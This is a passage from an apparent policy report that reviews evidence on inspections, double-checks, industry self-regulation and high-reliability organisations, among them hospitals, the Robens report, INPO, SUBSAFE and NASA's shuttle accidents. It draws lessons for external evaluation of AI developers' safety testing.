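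To check whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers assigned the hospitals false inspection dates 1,000 times. The drop was larger with the real dates than with 99.5 per cent of the false ones, so a coincidence is unlikely, but this doesn't explain what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in admissions, length of stay, or the infection rates and patient safety indicators they examined. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggested that staff concentrate harder and make better clinical decisions when they are observed, and Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer. Jena's explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the staff's concentration.

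Whatever they did, they didn't keep it up, since death rates were back to normal in the weeks after the visit. The design can detect only temporary effects, because if the prospect of inspection makes hospitals safer all year round, that benefit is present in both the inspection weeks and the ordinary weeks. The Californian study has the opposite limitation, because a week of unusual care would not show up in annual injury counts.

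The hospital result suggests that an evaluator who spends a few weeks inside an AI developer may not see its usual practice. Staff may record decisions more carefully or escalate more doubts while the evaluator is there. An accurate report of those weeks could then be a poor guide to how staff work in the month before the next launch.

### A second nurse's check

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. The second nurse is a colleague, not an outsider, but the arrangement raises the same question about whether the first person checks less carefully. Researchers can also watch the checking directly.

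*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules and how to improve their adherence. In one of these studies, at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, Westbrook and colleagues had trained observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' records.

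The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and its written policy required the two nurses to work independently, without telling each other what they expected to find. They did so for 36 doses, or 1 per cent. Another 92.5 per cent had what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information such as the drug's name, and the second nurse may then see what they expect. The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

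Doses with a compulsory second check had 72 errors per hundred, and those without a complete one had 71. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistakes of timing. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a second check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The study's main weakness is that so few doses went without a check, and so few had an independent one, that it can't show whether independent checking works. Its results do show that a hospital can achieve over 90 per cent compliance with a double-checking rule even though nurses almost never check independently, as the rule requires. The researchers estimated that the required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian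 dollars a year.

For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per hundred, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. They may have been using the second check where they felt unsure, which is where it should help most. But nurses who ask for a check may be more careful in general, or may have had more time that day, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

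*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, describes how primed checks arise. The wards required two signatures, but the nurses were short of time and colleagues, so they developed a way of checking that produced the signatures. The researchers called it "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday and hadn't changed since. Zhao and colleagues add that responsibility can shift between the two checkers and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

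An outsider who reviews an AI developer's tests is also making a primed check if they see the developer's results and conclusions first. OpenAI's assessors for gpt-oss worked roughly this way and still found things to change. Experts with time to argue may resist priming better than a nurse mid-shift, but they would learn more if they wrote down what they expected the tests to show before reading the results.

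Before 2026 there was little good evidence on whether the second check helps when nurses do it properly. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double checks to fewer errors. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulated emergency. Nurses who double-checked found more of the errors but still missed many. On one measure, seven of 21 pairs found the error with a double check, compared with two of 22 without.

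A larger simulation has since tested independent checks directly. It paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and hid errors among the drugs they checked. Every pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. Nurses checking alone found 66 per cent of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 78 per cent. If each nurse in a pair had still found 66 per cent and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 89 per cent. The second check therefore gave about half the improvement predicted by multiplying the miss rates.

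Part of the loss came from first checkers slackening. The researchers compared nurses working alone with nurses acting as the first of two checkers, who knew that someone would follow. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26 per cent more errors alone than as first checkers. In this group, pairs found 67 per cent of errors and single nurses found 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Among experienced nurses, single nurses found 63 per cent and pairs found 83 per cent. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring p with and without another checker, and p fell for the less experienced nurses when there was a second checker. The main reservation is that nurses in a two-hour simulation with no real patient may not behave as they do on a ward.

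### Conditions that go with each result

The table sorts the findings by the pattern they fit best. Only the last row contains a measurement of the first checker's own performance.

| Setting | The other check | Pattern | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies' accounts | An annual audit of controls, absent at exempt companies | Probably complementarity | Misreported controls and company performance |
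| Dangerous workplaces | An occasional inspection | Complementarity, or repairs that last | Injuries over several years |
| Hospitals | A week-long visit, every 18 to 36 months | Effort that lasts only during the visit | Deaths within 30 days |
| Simulated drug rounds | A colleague who checks every dose | Substitution among less experienced nurses | Errors that each nurse found |

Substitution appeared where the second checker was certain to come, looked at exactly the same thing, and could correct a mistake with little consequence for the person who made it. In the terms of the illustration, q seemed high and K was low. Factory managers can rely much less on an inspector who visits once in several years. They have to run the factory the rest of the time, and they may face a fine if the inspector finds a violation. It is impossible to say whether K exceeds L here, the condition for complementarity,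 without knowing what injuries cost each employer.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because auditors come back every year and the evidence on company accounts still leans towards complementarity. The law requires managers to carry out and sign their own assessment, and they can't count the auditor's work as one of their controls. Serious weaknesses also become public. The nurses in Sydney had a rule about independence too, but the paperwork couldn't show whether a check was independent or primed, because both produced the same two signatures.

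The hospital visits also had high stakes, but their effect faded. A likely reason is that hospital staff responded with extra attention, which is tiring to maintain, while workplaces responded with repairs and new routines, which stay in place. This is a guess, because the comparison is between two industries studied with different research designs. It suggests that a new automated test that runs on every later version of a model would improve a developer's verification for longer than two weeks of unusually careful reviews.

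The effects of these conditions are also hard to separate. The auditor differs from the second nurse in frequency of checks, legal duties, publicity and professional independence, and no study here changed one of these while holding the others fixed. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer by changing the auditors' incentives. With so few settings, several different lists of conditions could fit the results equally well.

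Measuring outcomes has a further limitation for AI. Injuries and deaths are common enough for researchers to detect a change of a few per cent, but the worst failures of an AI system may be so rare that a developer could halve its internal checking for years without any visible rise in harm. To learn whether an evaluator's arrival has weakened a developer's own tests, researchers will have to examine the tests, starting with a record of what the staff had found before the evaluator arrived.

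## Keeping safety the organisation's own job: self-regulating industries

On the evidence so far, workplace inspections and audits of company controls tend to make organisations more careful. Yet people who have run or regulated dangerous industries have often believed that outside rules as a whole make organisations less careful, because managers subject to detailed rules come to see safety as the government's job and gradually stop doing it themselves. Studies of single inspections can't test this belief, because they compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones that are subject to the same rules.

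### The Robens report on British workplaces

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the nationalised coal industry, to review safety at work. Accidents were killing about 1,000 workers a year and injuring about half a million. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the committee saw no clear trend within that decade and feared that progress had stalled.

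*Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually called the Robens report, named apathy as the most important single reason for accidents. Serious accidents are rare in any one person's experience, so ordinary work doesn't teach people to expect them. Britain had nine groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. The committee thought this quantity of law made the apathy worse, because it led employers and workers across the country to see safety as something outsiders impose rather than as their own responsibility.

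The committee's evidence suggests that the rules missed most of the danger, but it doesn't show that they made anyone careless. The committee had heard that perhaps one reported accident in six involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and could trace only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error.

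A direct test would compare workplaces that had many rules with workplaces that had few. About five million people in Britain worked in places that no safety statute covered, such as schools, hospitals and haulage depots, but those places probably kept too few accident records for a fair comparison.

The remaining evidence is testimony from people who knew the factories. In 1961 the Chief Inspector of Factories complained that many employers seemed to rely on his inspectors to deal with safety problems, according to *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015), a history of the Robens committee's ideas. The committee noticed something similar inside firms. The law already required some shipbuilders and construction companies to appoint safety officers, with discouraging results, and the committee observed that a compulsory appointment can lead everyone else to act as if they were less responsible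 for safety. The same could happen at an AI developer that appoints a head of safety because a regulator insists on it.

The committee wanted to keep inspectors alongside self-regulation. It recommended that employers write down their safety policy, consult their workers and report accidents in their annual reports. One director in each firm should take responsibility for safety. A single national authority would employ the inspectors, who could order improvements or stop dangerous work without going to court. They would prosecute only flagrant, wilful or reckless offences.

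Parliament passed much of this into law as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Its central duty requires employers to ensure their workers' safety so far as is reasonably practicable. This general duty requires more internal verification than a detailed rule would. An employer told to fit a guard to a certain machine knows when the job is finished, but under a general duty it has to look for the dangers itself and may have to answer for any it missed.

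The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which speaks for British unions, had objected that general duties are hard to enforce. It told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of a general duty (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*). In a House of Lords debate, one speaker defended the plan by saying that companies would not be left to themselves in the hope that they would start paying attention for no particular reason (Hansard, *Safety and Health at Work*). The new duty was meant to give them a reason to pay attention. Later accident figures are a poor guide to whether it did, because, as Ashton points out, whole industries have since disappeared from Britain.

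### Production pressure and the committee's evidence

Two sociologists in Bristol, Nichols and Armstrong (1973), rejected the diagnosis of apathy within a year. Their pamphlet, *Safety or profit*, examined a large firm that had plenty of accidents despite its progressive managers, well-developed safety organisation and safety-conscious workers. Housden (1974), in a sympathetic review in a socialist magazine, reports that they described five of these accidents, largely in the workers' own words, and traced every one to the pressure to keep production going.

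The five accidents at one firm show that accidents happen even where nobody is apathetic, which counts against a theory that makes apathy the main cause. They can't show how often production pressure is to blame across the country. In the earlier illustration of a developer and an outsider, production pressure raises a, the cost of checking. A worker who stops a machine to check it loses output, however much they care about safety. A safety team at an AI developer may be just as conscientious and still drop a test because the launch date is fixed.

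Nichols and Armstrong also thought the law was too weak to have had the effect the committee described. Fewer than one accident in a hundred led to a prosecution, and fines averaged £40. It is hard to see why employers would rely on such weak enforcement to keep workplaces safe. But they could have assumed that their workplaces were safe because they heard nothing from inspectors, and a weak overseer may encourage that kind of reliance as much as a strong one.

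Sirrs, working from the committee's archives, found that the committee's view of the law came largely from the officials who administered it. Civil servants from the Department of Employment prepared its briefing papers and sorted its evidence. The Chief Inspector of Factories told it early on that enforcement was bringing diminishing returns and that more prosecutions could do harm, and the committee accepted this without much scrutiny. It quickly dismissed the TUC's request for more inspectors and higher fines. By January 1971, before its members went abroad to study other countries' systems, it had already decided that there was a limit to what legislation could achieve and that the focus should be on attitudes.

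The committee may still have been right, since inspectors know a good deal about factories. But the inspectorate preferred persuasion to prosecution, so it had an interest in hearing that prosecution didn't work. The accident statistics were also less reliable than they looked. Reported accidents rose by almost a third in 1964, and Sirrs counts better reporting among the likely causes. Government surveys from the same period found that employers failed to report about 40 per cent of the accidents they should have.

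The most telling example in Sirrs's history is the safety committee, where managers and workers discuss hazards together. From 1956 the government urged firms to set up these committees voluntarily, but by 1964 the largest firms had fewer than when it started. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned that it would seek power to make them compulsory if progress stayed so poor. By 1969 the number had risen from 5,826 to 9,847, an increase of 69 per cent. This suggests that outside pressure does not always weaken internal effort. However, nobody measured what the new committees achieved, and firms trying to head off a law could have set up committees that did little.

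### Three Mile Island and the regulations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. It looked for the causes of those failures in how companies and their regulator had divided the work of thinking about safety.

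Both had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, such as a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. A large break happens so fast that machines have to respond automatically. Smaller failures develop slowly and leave more to the operators. They are also more likely, but the industry had studied them much less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reinforced this focus. The Kemeny Commission found that licence applicants had to analyse accidents with a single failure, but not accidents in which two systems failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC's strict requirements applied to components it classed as "safety-related". Other components were exempt from most requirements, even if they could affect safety.

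The nuclear companies spent immense effort on compliance, and the Kemeny Commission observed that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model of an agency and its overseer, the agency also neglects work that the overseer can't see, but it does so knowingly. The nuclear companies seem to have lost sight of the difference between meeting the regulator's requirements and being safe. That is worse, because a company that doesn't know it has neglected something won't go back to it when it has time. An AI developer could end up in the same position if its safety framework lists a few spectacular dangers and its staff come to treat passing the tests for those dangers as proof that the model is safe.

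Meanwhile, the NRC relied on the companies. It often lacked first-hand information, so its inspectors worked from the industry's records and frequently made no independent evaluation. Each side could therefore cite the other's work as a reason for confidence.

The Kemeny Commission's remedy differed from that of the Robens committee, which had blamed much the same habit of mind on too much law. The commission wanted a restructured regulator with strict standards, but it also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards that went beyond the regulator's. Each company would have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. The commission reasoned that a plant can meet every regulation and still be dangerous, so someone has to keep looking for hazards after it complies. But it had also found that, after years without a public injury, the industry's belief in its own safety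 had become a conviction, which made the industry poorly suited to working without supervision.

The Kemeny Commission's account of how attention drifted towards the regulations is detailed and plausible, but an inquiry into one accident can't show how much safer the plant would have been with fewer regulations. The commission acknowledged that it had not examined the whole industry, and other plants under the same extensive regulations did not melt down.

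### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and the Kemeny Commission suggested that it might run the industry's own programme. Every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Rees calls INPO's success surprising in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of the institute. The title refers to the operators' position after Three Mile Island. A second serious accident at any plant might have ended the industry, so even the best-run company depended on the worst-run one to operate safely.

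Every two years or so, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and compare what they do with the industry's best practice. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where operators tend to take shortcuts. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO keeps its grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who are likely to mind one another's opinions most. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. INPO made sure that Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, knew about his company's two nuclear reactors. The company ran dozens of power plants, and Morris said he was always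 clear about what was going on at the reactors but less so about two of its coal-fired units.

In the earlier illustration, private reporting went with a low K. INPO reports privately, yet a bad grade carries a heavy penalty, because the chief executive has to face peers who have seen it and who would share the consequences of an accident. Privacy may even help, since plant staff can be frank with visitors who won't repeat what they hear to a newspaper, but it means the public has to take the system largely on trust.

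Nuclear operators also have a financial interest in how the others behave, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, INPO's voluntary membership is close to compulsory in practice.

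Peer pressure did not always work, as Rees showed with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years to correct its management problems, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the most senior executives left. The episode suggests that companies take a private inspector's warnings more seriously when ignoring them may lead a public regulator to intervene.

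The industry's record since 1979 is good. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), which a federal commission on nuclear policy requested, found that reported injury and illness rates at nuclear plants were a quarter to a fifth of those at plants burning fossil fuels. The average radiation dose among workers who received any had fallen by more than 90 per cent. It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. There is no group of American plants without INPO to compare, the NRC changed its methods over the same years, and Stoneturn's researchers could not get a meeting with anyone at INPO. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, credit INPO's comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives with part of the improvement.

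Injuries to workers are also a weak guide to the chance of a reactor accident. In 2002 staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Checks by the plant, INPO and the NRC had failed to stop the corrosion for years. The NRC also went on relying on operators' word. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) reports that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. The group is a campaigning organisation, and the unverified improvements may have been sound, but the finding is uncomfortably close to what the Kemeny Commission had criticised twenty years earlier.

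The division of labour has lasted. INPO wrote the part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, on how the industry maintains safety, because the company that holds a plant's licence is primarily responsible for the plant's safety.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The American chemical industry's formative disaster came in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes covering matters such as pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. Members had to sign up, but the association did not require outsiders to check whether they followed the codes, and a company that fell short had little reason to fear expulsion.

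In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions figures that federal law requires plants to report, and weighted the emissions by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry, so that large plants would not be rated as dirtier just because of their size.

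Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. They had the most room to improve, but after joining, members improved more slowly relative to their industry than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the work, and that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The study can't show what the members would have done without Responsible Care. Their pollution may have been unusually hard to reduce, and the emissions figures leave out other things the codes covered, such as emergency planning. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that shared codes and the example of better companies would be enough. The association later made independent certification a condition of membership, which suggests it had come to see the lack of outside checks as a weakness.

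In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when individual companies keep such promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that comes forward also commits to policing its own operations from then on. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to see which ones followed through with better compliance.

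Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment to police themselves if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. Here too, outside oversight and self-policing were complements, which contradicts the idea that companies police themselves best when inspectors stay away. Plants were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record of compliance. Regulators don't choose at random which plants to watch or threaten, so some of these differences may reflect how the plants already differed. The result for poor compliers is discouraging either way, because better self-policing would do the most good at those plants.

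The finding about threats also casts doubt on how much the 69 per cent rise in British safety committees achieved. Firms that set up a committee to avoid a law resemble the American plants that promised to police themselves because a regulator was threatening them. Threats seem to be good at getting firms to make commitments, but steady inspection does more to get those commitments carried out.

### Why self-regulation held in some industries

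INPO and Responsible Care both followed a disaster and asked companies to do more than the law required, but only INPO sent people to check. A nuclear company that neglected its plant could expect INPO's inspectors to recognise the neglect and tell the owner's competitors and colleagues, and the NRC could also intervene. Without such inspections, a chemical company could sign the Responsible Care codes and carry on as before. In the illustration's terms, Responsible Care had a q near zero, so its K hardly mattered.

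Industry inspectors probably can't replace the regulator. INPO needed the NRC's backing at Peach Bottom, and Short and Toffel found the best results where regulators were most active. A regulator too close to its industry, as Japan's was before the 2011 Fukushima accident, can't provide the same backing.

Not every industry could copy INPO. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran it, listed several ways nuclear power was unusual. American plants used essentially the same technology and had few secrets to protect from one another. Their owners mostly served separate regions and competed little, and they had all lived through the same accident. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A developer's engineers would learn a great deal from two weeks inside a rival, so the rival has good reason to refuse them. A developer may also gain customers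 from a scandal at a rival, whereas an electricity company in Michigan gained nothing from an accident in Pennsylvania.

AI developers still depend partly on each other's safety, because a serious accident at one could lead governments to restrict them all. That fear seems unlikely to make them inspect and grade one another while no such accident has happened. Employing inspectors through a joint body, rather than borrowing them from competitors, would reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets, but these inspectors might know less about current practice than engineers who do the work every day.

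A developer could adopt part of INPO's method on its own. Its board could ask an external evaluator to grade the company's internal testing and present the grade in person, with the chief executive in the room. The chief executive would not feel the pressure of hearing the grade in front of competitors, but would find it harder to remain less informed about the safety tests than about the launch date.

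## Pairing internal checks with outside scrutiny: high-reliability organisations

INPO inspects how people at a nuclear plant work as well as whether they follow the rules. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to describe the working habits that keep such places safe. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began in 1984 to study what became known as high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work every day and have few accidents. They studied air traffic control, electricity grids, nuclear power stations and two US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, several people check the same settings all day, so one might expect them to slacken, as the less experienced nurses did in the drug-checking simulation.

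### Overlapping checks on an aircraft carrier

An aircraft landing on a carrier uses a hook to catch a steel cable stretched across the deck. Crews below deck set four braking engines to suit each aircraft's weight and speed. If they set an engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can pull the hook off, and if they set it for too light an aircraft, the plane can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

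Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe how the ship guards against wrong settings. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, so one team's slip affects only one engine. A wrong order from the control tower could affect all four, so the tower has further cross-checks. Staff in two places repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything that sounds wrong.

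The carrier Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, after about a million individual settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting costing an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million.

That figure counts only the errors that nobody caught. The Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the first person makes a mistake. The crews below deck may be extremely careful, or the listeners may be correcting their mistakes every day. An organisation that wants to know whether its first check is weakening has to record the errors its second check catches.

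Rochlin and colleagues give some reasons why the crew might stay alert. Listeners know one another's jobs and compare what they hear with their own idea of the correct routine, whereas a nurse doing a primed check may have little to compare. The crew turns over almost completely every forty months, and half the officers change each year, so the crew is always training somebody and newcomers keep questioning how things are done. The researchers thought a stable, routine job would be more likely to breed complacency. This is plausible, but they inferred it from watching ships that were already doing well, and they acknowledge that high turnover also wastes a lot of experience.

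### Authority to stop and rewards for owning up

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors may later criticise the decision, but they don't penalise sailors if they were wrong, and they often congratulate them publicly if they were right.

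La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describe a similar shift in air traffic control. When traffic is heavy, colleagues of any rank gather behind the controller with the busiest screen and point out possible conflicts. Authority moves to the people who know most about the immediate problem, and returns to the normal hierarchy when traffic eases. Paul Schulman, who studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, found value in having departments with different theories of how the plant could fail, since they are less likely to overlook the same problem.

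These organisations also reward people for reporting their own errors. In a frequently retold case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft already in the air had to divert to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

This is consistent with the earlier illustration, in which internal checking falls if the organisation loses little when an outsider finds a fault. The seaman found the fault himself, and punishing him would have discouraged internal checking, because the next person to lose a tool might have kept quiet. An organisation can be lenient about faults that its staff report and still lose a lot when an outsider finds one.

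### Well-informed outsiders

During a long period without accidents, precautions start to look like waste, and someone will propose cutting them. In his chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), La Porte therefore counts outside "watchers", such as congressional committees and investigating boards, among the conditions that sustain high reliability. Watchers can do little to preserve good habits at a plant if they hear about it only after an accident, so the organisation has to keep giving them credible and timely information about its operations.

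The carrier study describes how the Navy, to save money, cut one ship's preparation for deployment by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea. The outside referees adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate, and the crew got through. Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the officers and crew were openly unhappy with their own performance. They also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is slow to admit it isn't ready. Evaluators who adjust the test for such an organisation remove one of the few checks that might stop it from going ahead before it is ready.

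### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the system for emptying the ballast tanks had then failed to bring the submarine up. The shipyard had tested a few joints with ultrasound and found some substandard, but had not tested the rest.

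The Navy set up SUBSAFE before the end of that year. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan explained the programme to the House Science Committee in October 2003, when Congress was looking for lessons for NASA. SUBSAFE's purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. It doesn't cover the reactor, weapons, fires or whether the submarine completes its mission.

Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the building and repair of the Navy's ships, certifies each submarine before sea trials. The shipyard must first supply what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that somebody else can verify. For a welded joint, these would include records of the metal used and the inspection of the finished weld. An experienced engineer's opinion that the joint is sound doesn't count. If a yard later opens up a certified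 part of the submarine for repairs, it has to produce new records for that work.

Sullivan described three separate authorities over a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides which engineering options are acceptable. A safety and quality organisation checks that everyone has complied. The programme manager can choose only from the options the technical authority accepts and needs its permission to depart from a requirement, so the manager alone can't lower a standard to save time or money.

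The Navy audits submarines and organisations separately. A certification audit examines the evidence for one submarine before it sails. A functional audit examines how a shipyard or contractor carries out SUBSAFE work in general. The yards also audit themselves, and the Navy's auditors assess how well they do it. A yard that stopped checking itself would therefore fail the outside audit even if its latest submarine had no faults.

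These auditors come from outside the shipyard and are independent of the programme manager, but most of the system is still inside the Navy. In the Three Lines Model, the system is closer to a strong second and third line than to an external evaluator. The public has to trust that the Navy's leaders will keep the three authorities separate.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification. This record is remarkable, but it does not isolate the effect of SUBSAFE, because submarine design and training also improved, and the loss of one uncertified submarine could be chance.

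The system also has a weakness that doesn't show in its loss record. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel cast for Navy submarines. A colleague preparing to take over her job noticed the false results in 2017, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed. Demanding records instead of opinions makes it harder for people to fool themselves, but an auditor can't tell that records are made up just by reading them. The auditor would have to retest some of the steel.

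### How NASA came to accept known faults

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The cause was hot gas that escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, that had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding these seals. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who later joined the staff of the Columbia inquiry, asks in the NASA volume why they kept approving launches.

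Engineers first saw seal erosion on the second shuttle flight, although the design did not permit any. They calculated that the seal could tolerate more damage than it had suffered and accepted the erosion, which set a precedent for later decisions. The warnings that followed were hard to interpret because a flight with erosion might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others became so frequent that they seemed normal. Each safe return reinforced the belief that erosion was no threat, and NASA lowered its official rating of the risk.

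Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Staff had followed all the procedures and took this to mean they had done everything possible for safety. An auditor who checked only whether NASA followed its own procedures would probably have found little wrong.

Seventeen years later, insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981. NASA had classed the damage as a maintenance problem from the start, because it had always expected to replace some of the heat-resistant tiles. Engineers worried about O-ring erosion had left a trail of memos, but Vaughan found no such trail for the foam.

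### A safety office without independence

On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA and its contractor held a teleconference about the cold and the O-rings, and nobody invited a safety representative. The presidential commission on the accident told NASA to create a central safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office, but a NASA historical volume records that the office lacked that authority. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

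NASA also cut its safety staff after an initial increase, and passed more responsibility for safety to contractors. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) reports that a cost-cutting initiative called "faster, better, cheaper" and changes in government purchasing led to the deliberate dismantling of traditional reliability engineering.

In 2003 safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam that had hit Columbia, but NASA had given them neither a reason nor the standing to object. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and therefore no help to engineers who wanted to raise a concern.

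The board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power was meant to stop the process Vaughan had described, in which the shuttle programme reclassified its own warning signs as normal.

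After hearing that the board would recommend a new safety centre, NASA designed one and started building it before seeing the details. It then learned from the published report that the board wanted something different. Staff resisted the change partly because it conflicted with their ideas about who should be accountable. Their concern was reasonable, because a manager who can't decide technical questions may feel less responsible for the answers. SUBSAFE addresses this by making the programme manager produce the evidence before anyone else judges it.

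NASA was under outside scrutiny throughout. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was well informed and right to worry, but the panel could only advise. Congress and the White House had more power, and they also set NASA's budget and asked it to help build the International Space Station on schedule. The Columbia board therefore held them partly responsible for the accident.

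### The case against high-reliability research

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. At least one trait appears in both. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a can-do organisation, and the Columbia board blamed NASA's can-do attitude for some of its troubles. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that her group had studied parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. For example, a ship with excellent flight operations may handle its stores or navigation badly.

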